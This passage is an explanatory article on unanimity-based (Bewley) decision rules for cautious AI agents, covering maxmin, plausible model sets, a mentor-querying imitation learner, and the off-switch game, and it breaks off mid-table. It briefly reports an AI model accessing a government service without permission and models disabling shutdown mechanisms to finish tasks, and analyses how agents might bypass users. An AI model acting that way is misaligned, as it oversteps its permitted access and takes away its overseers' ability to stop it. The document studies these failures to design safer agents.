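# AI agents that act only when every plausible model agrees

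## Unanimity-based preferences and an agent built on them

A unanimity agent uses several models of the world and leaves its default course of action only when some alternative has a higher expected value under every model. The idea comes from the Yale economist Truman Bewley, who proposed it in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002; circulated since 1986) as a theory of how people choose when they do not know the probabilities. Bewley wanted to make rigorous Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, and uncertainty, where the chooser does not. Bayesian decision theory makes little use of this distinction, because a Bayesian assigns her own probabilities when none are known. Bewley suspected that people facing uncertainty often keep to the status quo instead, and that this might explain, among other things, why many kinds of insurance have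 no market.

The same reluctance is appealing in an AI agent, because a system that persists at a long task has more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem from internal use. In September 2026, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model looking for public statistics had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service without permission. A unanimity rule would have prevented this only if the system's default was to stop and at least one of its plausible models rated the intrusion no better than stopping.

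### Expected value and complete rankings

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For example, an agent that manages a field must decide before the season whether to plant early or leave the field fallow. Early planting has a payoff of 10 if the season is wet and −5 if it is dry, while leaving the field fallow has a payoff of 0 either way. These payoffs are measured in utility, so they already account for attitudes to risk. If the chance of a wet season is p, early planting has an expected value of 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5, which is above zero when p is greater than one third.

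An agent that maximises expected value therefore needs a single value for p. With that value it can rank any two options. Economists call this property completeness, meaning that in every pair, at least one option is at least as good as the other. In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) list completeness and transitivity as the two rationality conditions behind most economic analysis, and note that people who lack objective information about likelihoods sometimes violate both.

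Suppose the farm agent has several plausible forecasting models, which put the chance of a wet season between 0.3 and 0.6. Early planting is then worth between −0.5 and 4. One response is to reduce the range to a single probability. The LessWrong author So8res gives the usual argument for this, which is that we eventually have to act, even if a precise probability makes us uncomfortable, and acting means picking the most accurate figure we can and weighing the odds.

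Bewley replies that completeness has no normative support where nobody knows the probabilities. He separates two claims that are often called rationality. The first is that a person uses reason and the available information to serve her interests and values as best she can. The second is that everything she does expresses some preference. Bewley accepts the first and thinks the second is very likely false except as a matter of definition. On his view, a person can be perfectly rational and have no preference between planting and not planting, although she will do one or the other.

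### Bewley's representation theorem

What remains once completeness goes? Bewley keeps the other familiar conditions on preference. More utility is better. Preference is transitive, and nothing is better than itself. A small enough change in the payoffs does not overturn a strict preference. And preference satisfies independence: if the agent prefers y to z, it also prefers a lottery between x and y to a lottery between x and z at the same odds, and conversely. (Two further conditions tie the agent's conditional preferences to its unconditional ones and make it treat events of known probability in the ordinary way.)

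Write an option as a list of payoffs, one for each possible state of the world. Bewley proves that an agent meeting these conditions has a closed convex set Π of probability distributions over the states such that

the agent prefers x to y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π,

where E_π[x] is the expected value of x under the distribution π. The set Π is the agent's plausible set, its members are the models that the agent takes seriously, and x dominates y when the inequality holds for all of them.

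The proof starts from independence, which implies that the agent prefers x to y exactly when it prefers the list of payoffs x − y to getting zero in every state. Under the conditions, the differences that the agent prefers to zero form an open convex cone, which means that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. By a standard theorem of geometry, this cone is the set of points on the positive side of every plane in a family of planes through the origin. Since the cone contains every list with a gain in some state and a loss in none, the weights that define each plane are never negative, and they can be rescaled to add up to one, which makes them probabilities.

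With two states, the options that every plausible distribution favors over fallow form a wedge bounded by two lines. For the farm, those lines come from the distributions with p = 0.3 and p = 0.6, where p is the probability of the wet state. Compared with leaving the field fallow, planting early gains 10 in the wet state and loses 5 in the dry one. At p = 0.3 its expected value is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so it lies outside the wedge. Suppose the agent can also plant with cover, which cuts the dry-season loss to 3. The expected value is then 13p − 3, which ranges from 0.9 to 4.8, so this option lies inside the wedge. Only the two ends of the range need checking because expected value is linear in p. With three or more states, the plausible set can have many corners, or a rounded edge with no corners, and upper and lower probabilities for single events may no longer determine it.

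Requiring Π to be convex does not change the agent's preferences, because if x has higher expected utility than y under two models, it also does under any weighted average of them. A designer can therefore give the agent a finite list of models and get the same comparisons as if she had added every mixture of them. Closedness guarantees that the set contains a worst model for each option. If Π has a single member, the agent is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. Where the probability of an event is objectively known, all the members assign it that probability, so the agent ranks bets on a fair coin as an expected-utility maximiser would. It fails to rank options only when they depend on events of unknown probability, and Bewley uses the "fatness" of the set to measure how uncertain the agent is about those events.

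The prices at which an agent will trade also show its plausible set. The farm agent will buy a ticket that pays 1 if the season is wet for anything under 0.3, sell it for anything over 0.6, and do neither in between. A neighbouring agent with a range of 0.5 to 0.8 disagrees with it about the weather, but the two won't trade, because the neighbour buys only below 0.5 and the farm agent sells only above 0.6. By contrast, two expected-value maximisers with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.65 would trade at 0.55. One of Bewley's original puzzles was why bets between people who disagree are rare outside casinos and race tracks, when disagreement over decisions seems to be part of everyday life.

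Bewley did not regard the theorem as new and credited its essentials to Robert Aumann, Cedric Smith, Peter Walley and others. Later writers often state it in a weak form, with "at least as high" in place of "higher". Bewley derives the set of models from preferences, whereas someone designing an agent writes down the set first and computes the preferences from it. For the designer, the theorem guarantees that comparisons made by unanimity will be transitive and will respect independence, but it does not help in choosing which models to include.

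### Incomparable is different from indifferent

Under the farm agent's plausible set, neither early planting nor fallow dominates the other, so they are incomparable. Incomparability is different from a tie, and confusing the two leads to mistakes about how the agent will behave.

Indifference in Bewley's framework means that two options have equal expected value under every model. An expected-value maximiser with p at exactly one third is indifferent between early planting and fallow, and any subsidy for planting, however small, makes it prefer planting. For the farm agent, a subsidy of 0.2 raises the range of expected values for early planting from [−0.5, 4] to [−0.3, 4.2], so the options are still incomparable. Planting dominates only if the subsidy exceeds 0.5. A planting fee of 1 lowers the original range to [−1.5, 3], and fallow still does not dominate.

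Incomparability also lacks the transitivity that indifference should have. Early planting is incomparable with fallow, and fallow is incomparable with subsidised early planting, yet subsidised early planting dominates unsubsidised early planting. Bewley remarks that people who equate preference with choice will think no options are incomparable, since anyone who has picked x over y either will or will not take a small bribe to switch. He takes this as a reason to reject equating the two. In his view, an erratic choice between incomparable options is not inconsistent, because the person was not pursuing a settled goal in making it.

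The distinction matters in training language models. Developers commonly show a human annotator two answers, require her to choose one, and fit a model of her preferences to her choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that this procedure makes annotators appear irrational. An annotator who finds the two answers incomparable may choose at random, and so may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. A system that assumes complete preferences would treat the reversal as an error. The gaps in her preferences need not have the same source as the farm agent's, though. She may be unable to weigh one kind of good against another, whereas Bewley's agent always knows that 10 is better than 0 and lacks only a probability.

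### From a preference to an action

If the farm agent's preferences don't rank planting against not planting, it must still choose when the morning to plant comes, so it needs some way to fill the gap. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) point out in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that the preferences one can solidly justify are often incomplete, "yet decisions eventually have to be made."

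Bewley assumes inertia, meaning that the agent keeps to a status quo unless an alternative dominates it. He writes that without a rule of this kind, choices among incomparable options would be arbitrary. He presents inertia as "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", not as a consequence of rationality. His paper gives three versions, which differ in how they identify the status quo and the alternatives to it. He also uses inertia to answer the objection that haphazard choices would make the agent a money pump, accepting trades that leave it steadily poorer.

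A unanimity agent therefore needs a set of plausible models, a way to compare options and a default option. It computes the expected value of every available option, including the default, under each model. It keeps only the options that beat the default under every model, then picks one that no other option dominates. If no options remain, it continues with the default. For the farm agent, whose default is to leave the field fallow, early planting is ruled out because it fails to beat fallow at p = 0.3. Planting with cover beats fallow throughout the range, so the agent plants if cover is available.

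The procedure can leave more than one acceptable answer. Suppose the agent can also sow millet, a hardy crop that returns 3 in a wet season and 2 in a dry one. Millet is worth 2 + p, between 2.3 and 2.6, so it dominates fallow, as planting with cover does. But the two crops are incomparable, because millet is better by 1.4 if p is 0.3 and cover is better by 2.2 if p is 0.6. The agent may choose either. Two copies with identical models and defaults could therefore act differently, and once a copy had settled on a crop, it would not switch to the other. Bewley accepts that this indeterminacy may count as a defect, since a theory should explain as much as it can, though he suspects that indeterminacy may also be real. A designer who wants predictable behaviour has to add a tie-breaking rule, and unanimity does not determine which one.

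An alternative to inertia is to count x as at least as good as y whenever some model, rather than every model, gives it at least as high an expected value. Nakamura and Yanagita present these "justifiable" preferences, which Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper introduced, as the opposite extreme from Bewley's. They rank every pair of options, but they are not transitive. In the farm example, early planting is at least as good as fallow (under p = 0.6), and fallow is at least as good as early planting with the 0.2 subsidy (under p = 0.3), but no model gives unsubsidised planting as high an expected value as subsidised planting. An agent built on these preferences would also act on its most optimistic model alone, which the unanimity design is meant to prevent.

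### The same field under three rules

The main alternative to unanimity is maxmin. A maxmin agent values each option at its lowest expected value over the plausible set and chooses the option with the highest value. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised the rule in 1989. Unlike unanimity, maxmin ranks every pair of options and needs no default. The table compares it with a unanimity agent and with an expected-value maximiser that uses the middle of the range, p = 0.45.

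| Default | Alternative on offer | Unanimity agent | Maxmin agent | Expected-value maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallow | Plant early | Leaves fallow | Leaves fallow | Plants early |
| Fallow | Plant with cover | Plants with cover | Plants with cover | Plants with cover |
| Fallow | Plant with cover, or sow millet | Either crop | Sows millet | Plants with cover |
| Plant early | Leave fallow | Plants early | Leaves fallow | Plants early |

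In the first row, the maximiser calculates an expected value of 1.75 and acts, while the other two agents decline because one model gives −0.5. Their caution avoids an expected loss of 0.5 if p is really 0.3, but gives up an expected gain of 4 if p is 0.6. So8res makes the same complaint using a coin whose chance of heads is unknown but lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A maxmin agent refuses a bet on heads and the matching bet on tails, because each could have an expected value of −6 cents, although each would be worth 5 cents if the coin were fair. It accepts the two bets together, for a guaranteed 10 cents. A unanimity agent whose default is not betting does the same. So8res objects that accepting the pair doesn't help if the second bet never arrives, and many opportunities in life do pass before a matching one appears.

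So8res also doubts that people's preference for known odds supports rules of this kind, because much of that preference may be suspicion. A bookmaker who offers even money on an unfamiliar tennis player probably knows something the bettor doesn't, and a Bayesian with the same suspicion would refuse the bet too. This is a fair point about human psychology, but it is less relevant to a machine, whose designer can choose a decision rule for the behavior it produces. So8res grants that a rational agent with such preferences may be possible.

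Unanimity and maxmin coincide in the first two rows because Fallow is worth 0 under every model, so an option beats it under every model exactly when its worst case is above 0. Gilboa and colleagues use this fact to connect the two rules. They treat unanimity as the test for choices that the chooser can convince others are right, and maxmin as a description of choices that others cannot convince her are wrong. They link the rules with two conditions. Consistency requires the complete ranking to respect every unanimous preference. Caution requires the chooser to favour a sure thing over an uncertain option unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every model. Given their other axioms, the conditions hold exactly when unanimity and maxmin use the same set of plausible models. Maxmin is then one way of completing a unanimity-based preference. They acknowledge that Caution is a demanding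 assumption and that many people find worst-case evaluation unreasonable.

In a choice between the default and one alternative, a maxmin agent will switch whenever a unanimity agent would. The unanimity agent switches only if the alternative does better than the default under every plausible model. That includes the model under which the alternative does worst, so the default's worst case must be lower than the alternative's. An expected-value maximiser whose single model comes from the plausible set will switch too, because the alternative also does better under that model.

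The reverse fails, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the weather and payoffs are the same, but early planting was already the plan when the option of leaving the field fallow came up. The maxmin agent calls off the planting because planting has a worst case of −0.5 and fallow has a worst case of 0. The unanimity agent plants because fallow is better under p = 0.3 but worse under p = 0.6. Bewley draws the same contrast with insurance, which maxmin choosers are very likely to buy and unanimity choosers may well refuse. Suppose the farm agent, already committed to early planting, can sign a contract to give up 3 in a wet season in return for 2 in a dry one. A maxmin agent signs because the contract raises the worst case from −0.5 to 0. A unanimity agent refuses because the contract loses 1 on average under p = 0.6.

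The unanimity agent is conservative in the literal sense that it sticks to whatever it was already going to do. If its default is to leave a field fallow, it won't gamble on the weather by planting, but with the same models and payoffs it will take that gamble if it was already planning to plant, even though it could cancel without penalty.

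## Which models count as plausible

Bewley's theorem leaves the choice of models to the designer. The farm agent's forecasts ran from 0.3 to 0.6, and a slightly different range would have changed what it planted.

### Larger sets leave fewer preferences

Adding a model to the plausible set can remove a unanimous preference but cannot create one. If one option has a higher expected value than another under every model in a set, the same holds for any subset. A designer can therefore make the agent leave its default in fewer cases by adding models, or in more cases by removing them. The table shows this for the farm agent, which leaves land fallow by default and can instead plant early, plant with cover or sow millet.

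| Chance of a wet season | Options that dominate fallow | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 only | Early planting, cover, millet | Plants with cover |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Cover, millet | Either of the two |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | Millet | Sows millet |
| 0 to 1 | Millet | Sows millet |

When the set includes every probability from 0 to 1, an option dominates leaving the field fallow only if it pays more in both wet and dry seasons, and millet is the only crop that does.

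In the second row, however, widening the range from 0.45 alone to 0.3–0.6 makes millet an acceptable choice, because cover no longer dominates it. A larger set of plausible models never gives the agent a new reason to leave its default, but it can make more of the alternatives that still beat the default acceptable.

The number of models matters less than how much they disagree about the decision. A hundred models with forecasts between 0.4 and 0.5 restrict the farm agent less than two models with forecasts of 0.3 and 0.6. Under all hundred, early planting is worth at least 1, so it dominates leaving the field fallow.

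### Lists, intervals and cut-offs

The simplest method is to write the list of plausible models by hand. The farm's owner might include three forecasting models that she trusts and one that she thinks is too gloomy but can't rule out. This method relies on her having thought of everything that matters. A hand-written list also doesn't shrink as evidence comes in, so the agent is as cautious after a hundred seasons as in its first, unless the owner adds a rule for removing models.

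A confidence region does shrink as data accumulates. Suppose the farm has records for 40 seasons, 18 of them wet. The estimate is 0.45, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.60, which is the range the farm agent has been using. With 160 seasons and the same share of wet ones, the interval narrows to about 0.37 to 0.53. Early planting is then worth at least 0.5 under every model, so the agent plants early.

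The interval is reliable only if seasons are independent draws with a constant chance of rain. If the climate is changing, more records produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. The 95% means that if many farms each computed one interval from their own records, about one in twenty of those intervals would miss the true chance. If an agent recomputes its interval every season, the chance that at least one interval misses is higher than 5%.

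The designer can also set a cut-off on likelihood, which is the probability of the data already seen under a given model. Models are kept if their likelihood is at least some fraction of the highest likelihood. For the 40 seasons, a fraction of one eighth keeps values of p from about 0.30 to 0.61, nearly the same range as before. Unlike an interval, this method lets the designer compare models that have no parameter in common, such as a physical simulation and a farmer's rule of thumb.

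But likelihood measures only how well a model fits the past. A model that matches the best one on all 40 recorded seasons but predicts that drought is certain next year has the same likelihood, so it stays in the plausible set. If the class of candidates is rich enough, it contains a model like this for almost any decision, and the agent hardly ever leaves its default.

A model's posterior weight is proportional to its likelihood multiplied by a prior weight, so the designer can treat contrived models as improbable from the start. The forum essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) mentions two versions: keep the 100 models with the most posterior weight, or keep every model above 0.01%. A fixed threshold can fail badly when many models share the weight. If 20,000 models have 0.005% each, the set is empty. Every option then dominates every other, because the set contains no model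 that could be a counterexample.

### An imitator that keeps its best-supported models

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses a relative threshold, which keeps the set of plausible models from being empty. In imitation learning, a program learns to act like a person by watching them. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, as if a learner driver got a new car after each crash. Cohen and colleagues allow no restarts, even in training, so one mistake can change everything that follows.

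The imitator starts with a finite or countable class of models of the person it imitates, called the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability to every action she might take, given the whole history so far. Each model also has a prior weight, and the weights sum to one. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose herself, because its own actions are not evidence about her.

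At every step the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight, from the largest down. The model in place n enters the plausible set if

w(πₙ) ≥ α · [w(π₁) + w(π₂) + … + w(πₙ)],

where w(πₙ) is its posterior weight and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. In words, the model's weight must be at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Suppose five models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and α is 0.1. The third needs at least 0.095 and gets in with 0.10. The fourth needs 0.099 and has only 0.04, so it stays out, and so does the fifth. The top model always passes. No more than 1/α models can pass, because the model in place n is at most as heavy as the average of the first n. A smaller α makes the set larger and the imitator more cautious.

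The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. In the example below, three models remain in the set, and the demonstrator is a farmer who might plant, sow millet or wait.

| | Plant | Sow millet | Wait | Ask |
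|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

This agent is related to the unanimity agent but differs in two ways. Its models predict a person's behaviour and contain no payoffs, so it never compares expected values. It also responds to disagreement gradually, asking a mentor more often the more its models differ. Like the unanimity agent, it defers by default, in this case to the mentor, and it gives an action zero probability if any single model in the set does. Cohen and colleagues took the idea of a minimum over well-supported models from a pessimistic reinforcement learner that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020.

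### What the theorems guarantee

Everything depends on whether the true model of the demonstrator stays in the set. If it does, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than she would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance that the true model stays in the set at every step, for ever, is at least

1 − α/w,

where w is the true model's prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance is at least 99.9%. If α is as large as w, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

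The set can lose the true model only if that model's posterior weight falls below α, because the sum in the entry rule never exceeds one. The reciprocal of this weight starts at 1/w, and its expected value never goes up, as Cohen notes in the comments on his post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). A positive quantity with this property has a chance of at most α/w of ever climbing from 1/w to 1/α, which gives the bound. This guarantee is stronger than that of a confidence interval because it covers the imitator's whole lifetime.

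An imitator that always asked would satisfy it trivially, so the paper also limits the asking. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The sum over infinitely many steps is finite, so θₜ must tend to zero. The imitator may never stop asking, but it asks less and less often. Making the imitator more cautious by making α ten times smaller, though, makes the bound a thousand times larger. Since α has to be below w, the bound grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness of their approach. They don't know whether a better rate is possible.

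Three further results hold while the true model is in the set. The imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The divergence between the history that the imitator produces and the one the demonstrator would have produced grows more slowly than time, so the divergence per step goes to zero. And an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The last two results assume that the environment responds the same way whoever chose the action. The guarantee about unlikely events is also loose. As the demonstrator's probability of causing a disaster shrinks, the bound on the imitator's probability shrinks only about as fast as the inverse cube of a logarithm, so dividing her risk by a million divides the bound by far less than a million.

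### The travel agency

The paper tests the imitator on a toy problem. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator tells her colleagues, yes or no, whether it should have each of four features: many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local food and a photogenic look. For each client and each feature, she answers yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client's taste. There are twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, which gives 531,441 models. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other taste more than 100 times better than the client's own.

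Cohen and colleagues set α at 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It asked the demonstrator an average of 486.75 (± 52.63) times per run, or on about 1.5% of steps, and no client quit. The imitator has no reason to ask on five out of eight steps, because no client wants a restaurant and every model predicts that the demonstrator sends nothing. Its queries amount to about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps with a request.

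At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported model gave a probability of 0.222 for one client and one set of four answers. Other models still counted as plausible gave values from 0.111 to 0.444. The imitator is cautious, so it used the lowest value, 0.111.

The imitator asked far fewer questions here than the theorem's upper limit. If all the models start with equal weight, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is uninformative because a run of 32,768 steps cannot involve more than 32,768 questions. The bound on the chance of losing the true model is informative, at less than one in a hundred million. The experiment shows that the method can need few questions when models are easy to tell apart. It can't show what happens when no model is right, because the demonstrator was one of the 531,441 models by construction.

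### When no model is true, or nobody knows its weight

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They call the assumption that the class contains the true model "infeasible" in many realistic contexts, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person. They hope, but have not proved, that a close approximation would be enough, so that if the best model in the class rarely causes a certain disaster, the imitator rarely does either.

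If no model in the class is true, the protection can fail through bad luck. Suppose one of the farm agent's models forecasts well in El Niño years, another forecasts well in all other years, and none does both. A long run of El Niño years can push the second model's posterior weight below the cut-off. The agent then drops the only model that forecasts well in other years, and when those years return, the remaining models may agree on a mistake.

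Cohen argues in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the assumption that the set contains a correct model is easier to meet in imitation. An agent that models the whole world must also model itself, while an imitator models only a person and can be bigger than that person. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* rejects this as unrealistic. Even if someone's behaviour depended on only 100 neurons with ten relevant settings each, the set would need 10¹⁰⁰ models to guarantee that it included an exact copy of her. If the set holds only approximations, the good one must never fall too far behind its rivals in predictive accuracy, including rivals that are merely lucky. Both points can be true, since Cohen's concerns what is possible in principle and the essay's concerns what anyone could compute.

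The other problem is choosing α. It should be a few orders of magnitude below w, but the programmers don't know w. If they could identify the true model, they would have no need to imitate. The set may lose the true model if α is too high, and the bound on asking becomes very large if α is too low. The paper gives no general guidance on estimating w, because the answer depends entirely on the prior.

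In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one reader estimates that a correct model of a human has a prior weight, w, of probably less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. The same reader describes a case in which so small a weight would make the method unworkable. There are N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. Each wrong model errs alone at one decision, and at one further decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the wrong models make the same catastrophic prediction. The imitator has to ask every time because it can't distinguish a lone error from a lone correct objection, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w.

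Cohen accepts the case but doubts that it is typical. He expects at least half of the wrong models to fail on each new observation early on, so that the true model's weight rises exponentially. The paper suggests using this by having the demonstrator act alone for a while, then taking the resulting posterior as the new prior. The remaining wrong models would be those that match the demonstrator perfectly until some important moment and then deviate. The outcome depends on how much weight these have compared with the true model.

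The two disagree about this ratio, and neither has a proof. Cohen expects it to be small, because a deviating model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it, which should make it more complex than the intended model. The reader replies that a deviating model could reach the same predictions with a shorter program, for example by deriving a compressed description of the demonstrator and then running it. If this saved 100 bits, there could be about 2¹⁰⁰ deviating models simpler than the intended one.

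Another commenter sketches a way to limit how often the agent asks the demonstrator, in the simplified case of two actions and a demonstrator who never acts at random. The designer discards every model with a prior weight below some known δ and assumes that harmful models have a total weight of at most ε. If the agent acts on a wide enough margin of support instead of requiring unanimity, it asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ times. But δ has to be a lower bound on the true model's prior weight, so the designer still has to know something about w.

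### Separately trained networks

Modern machine learning usually trains one neural network by gradient descent, which produces a single hypothesis rather than a posterior over a list of models. A natural substitute for the plausible set is to train, say, 100 networks with different random starting points and settings, and require them to agree.

Running 100 networks takes about 100 times the computation of running one. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* says the number needed depends on the quality of the training method. It estimates that if 10% of training runs produce a safe system, about ten runs give a high chance of including one. That estimate is a little generous, because ten independent runs include a safe system 65% of the time, and raising the chance to 99% takes 44 runs. If only 0.01% of runs are safe, the number needed rises to tens of thousands.

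These figures assume that the runs succeed or fail independently, which is probably far from true, according to the essay. Suppose a training method has a 50% chance of never producing a safe network and a 50% chance of producing one in one run out of five. On average 10% of runs are safe, as before, but however many networks the designer trains, the chance that at least one is safe can't exceed 50%. Additional runs with the same data and architecture differ mainly in their starting point, while the designer's doubt is about the method they all share. Studies of language models have also found that different models' errors are correlated.

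The commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* disagree about whether anyone can do better. One says that searching for a network resembles searching for the single most probable model, and that efficient methods are likely to run one hypothesis most of the time. Keeping many would then multiply the compute needed for every prediction. Another commenter is more hopeful and suggests adding noise during training and evolving a population of networks. Alternatively, for each prediction, a second network could be trained to give the opposite answer, to see how much harder that answer is to fit. If it fits the data almost as easily, the data don't determine which answer is right. This method searches directly for a model that disagrees instead of waiting for a random restart to produce one. The commenter presents these ideas as speculation and reports no experiments.

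### Sets of values

The models so far differ only on matters of fact. A designer can be just as unsure about what the agent should value, and she can treat this uncertainty the same way. The agent then has a set Π of probability distributions and a set U of value functions, and it prefers x to y only if x has the higher expected value for every pairing of a distribution from Π with a value function from U.

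Suppose that planting with cover is the only alternative to fallow, but that it draws water from a wetland and does 4 units of damage there. The owner thinks that a unit of damage could reasonably count for 0.1 to 0.3 units of payoff. If she fixes this weight at 0.2, cover is worth at least 0.1 across the whole range of forecasts, so the agent plants. If she instead fixes the chance of a wet season at 0.45, cover is worth at least 1.65 whatever the weight, and the agent again plants. If she keeps both ranges, the agent is more cautious and leaves the field fallow, because cover is worth −0.3 under the driest forecast and the heaviest weight.

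*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) proposes giving an agent an ensemble of reward models that assign slightly different weights to the same objectives, such as safety and speed in a self-driving car. When these models disagree about which option is better, the agent would register a hard choice. Current systems mostly add up the objectives with fixed weights, which engineers tune by testing. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights express a defensible ethical judgment.

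A wider range of weights again makes the agent more cautious. If the designer allows every possible weighting, one option dominates another only if it is better on all objectives. Wang points out that this test cannot rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake, because the cake is better on one objective. So someone has to narrow the range by judging which trade-offs are permissible. More data may not remove the need for that judgment. Records of past seasons narrow the forecasts, but Wang thinks some conflicts between values would remain even with perfect information. The proposal is conceptual and untested, and Wang expects such an agent to be slower and more expensive to run. In driving or trading, pausing at every hard choice could also defeat the purpose of automation or create new dangers.

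A system can learn a set of values from people if they are free to decline a comparison. Benavoli and colleagues simulate a person who has two utility functions and may answer that neither option beats the other. From 100 of her choices among 60 options, their method recovers both functions, up to a rescaling that leaves her choices unchanged. Some critics say that AI agents should learn with sets of probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a learner with precise probabilities can still represent a person whose preferences have gaps, as their method does with a single ordinary Bayesian posterior. The method requires the number of utility functions as an input, which they set to two in this example.

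### Assistance and shutdown

Benavoli and colleagues then ask when an assistant with such a model of a person would leave her in control. They build on the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The assistant has a new plan to replace the status quo. It can carry out the plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the plan or switches the assistant off. The assistant aims to satisfy her preferences, but it can learn her utility function only from her past choices.

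If a user has a single utility function, an assistant that is uncertain about it has a reason to defer to her. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −4 to her, and the status quo is worth 0. Acting and doing nothing both have an expected value of 0, but deferring is worth 2, because she will stop the plan if it is bad. Deferring is still worth 1.6 if she makes the wrong call one time in ten. But if the assistant is certain that the plan is worth 4, deferring to someone with that error rate is worth only 3.6, so the assistant goes ahead without her. Benavoli and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy preferences as data. An assistant that kept only a single best estimate of the user's utility function never deferred.

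Forced choices make this worse by making her look error-prone. In the paper's model, she weighs her two utility functions slightly differently each time, so she looks least reliable where her values conflict. An assistant that is certain of her values then has a reason to bypass her, even though she has made no mistake.

If the assistant instead represents several utility functions and compares its actions by dominance, a rational person's answers no longer look like errors, and deferring to her is never dominated. This permits the assistant to defer but doesn't require it to, and implementing the plan may be undominated too. In the paper, the assistant takes no action when its actions are incomparable, so deferring by default would need a separate rule.

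An agent that acts only when all its value functions agree may not obey a shutdown command. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Suppose a designer gives a unanimity agent two value functions, one for obeying a shutdown command and one for completing the task. When the command comes, the two conflict, so neither stopping nor continuing dominates. An agent whose default is to continue would keep working.

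Adding the two functions together with a large bonus for obedience doesn't fully solve the problem, because enough tasks can always outweigh a fixed bonus. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic order instead, in which the assistant first compares options by whether they respect the command, and considers the task only to break ties. They warn against extending this carelessly to vaguer rules. Every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident, so an assistant that put "do not kill" strictly first might refuse to drive. A shutdown command is clearer, and designers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. They leave building such an ordering into a working system for future work.

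## How one model can block every action, and rules that loosen the veto

Suppose a unanimity agent has twenty models in its plausible set. Nineteen forecast that a new plan will do better than the default by 5, and one forecasts that it will do worse by 0.1. The agent keeps its default. It would do the same if the twentieth model forecast no difference, because a tie under one model prevents dominance.

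A single model can veto an action, keeping the agent at its default, simply by not forecasting a gain. It makes no difference how many other models forecast a gain, how probable the vetoing model is, or how large a loss it forecasts. The agent would still stay at its default if a million models forecast a gain, or if the vetoing model had a posterior weight of only 0.1%, in which case the average forecast would be a gain of 4.99.

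One model can also block every action at once. If the agent's choices have no effect on the outcome under some model, every option has the same value as the default under that model, so no option dominates the default. However, no single model can make the agent leave its default.

### Why keep the veto?

The model that blocks an action may be the true one, and the number of other models is poor evidence against it if they all share a training method. The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for their imitator also relies on the veto. If other models could outvote the one that gives an action the lowest probability, the guarantee would fail whenever the true model was outvoted.

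The most extreme model in the set determines whether the agent acts. Models at the edge of the set are often the ones the designer trusts least, and she may have included one only because she couldn't rule it out. If the set contains only models whose posterior probability is above a cut-off, a small difference in evidence can determine whether a model has a full veto or none.

The veto's value depends on the size of the losses. In the example, acting loses 0.1 if the twentieth model is true, and staying loses 5 if any other model is true. A designer would have to be more than 98% sure of the twentieth model for staying to be the better choice. If that model forecast a loss of 1,000, a probability of about 0.5% would be enough, but unanimity treats both cases the same way.

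### Quorums and cycles

One way to loosen the veto is a quorum. The agent prefers one option to another if at least d of its n models do, so with a quorum of nineteen out of twenty, the lone forecast of −0.1 no longer blocks the action. But the resulting preferences can be circular. The table gives the expected values of three actions under three models.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
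| Model 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

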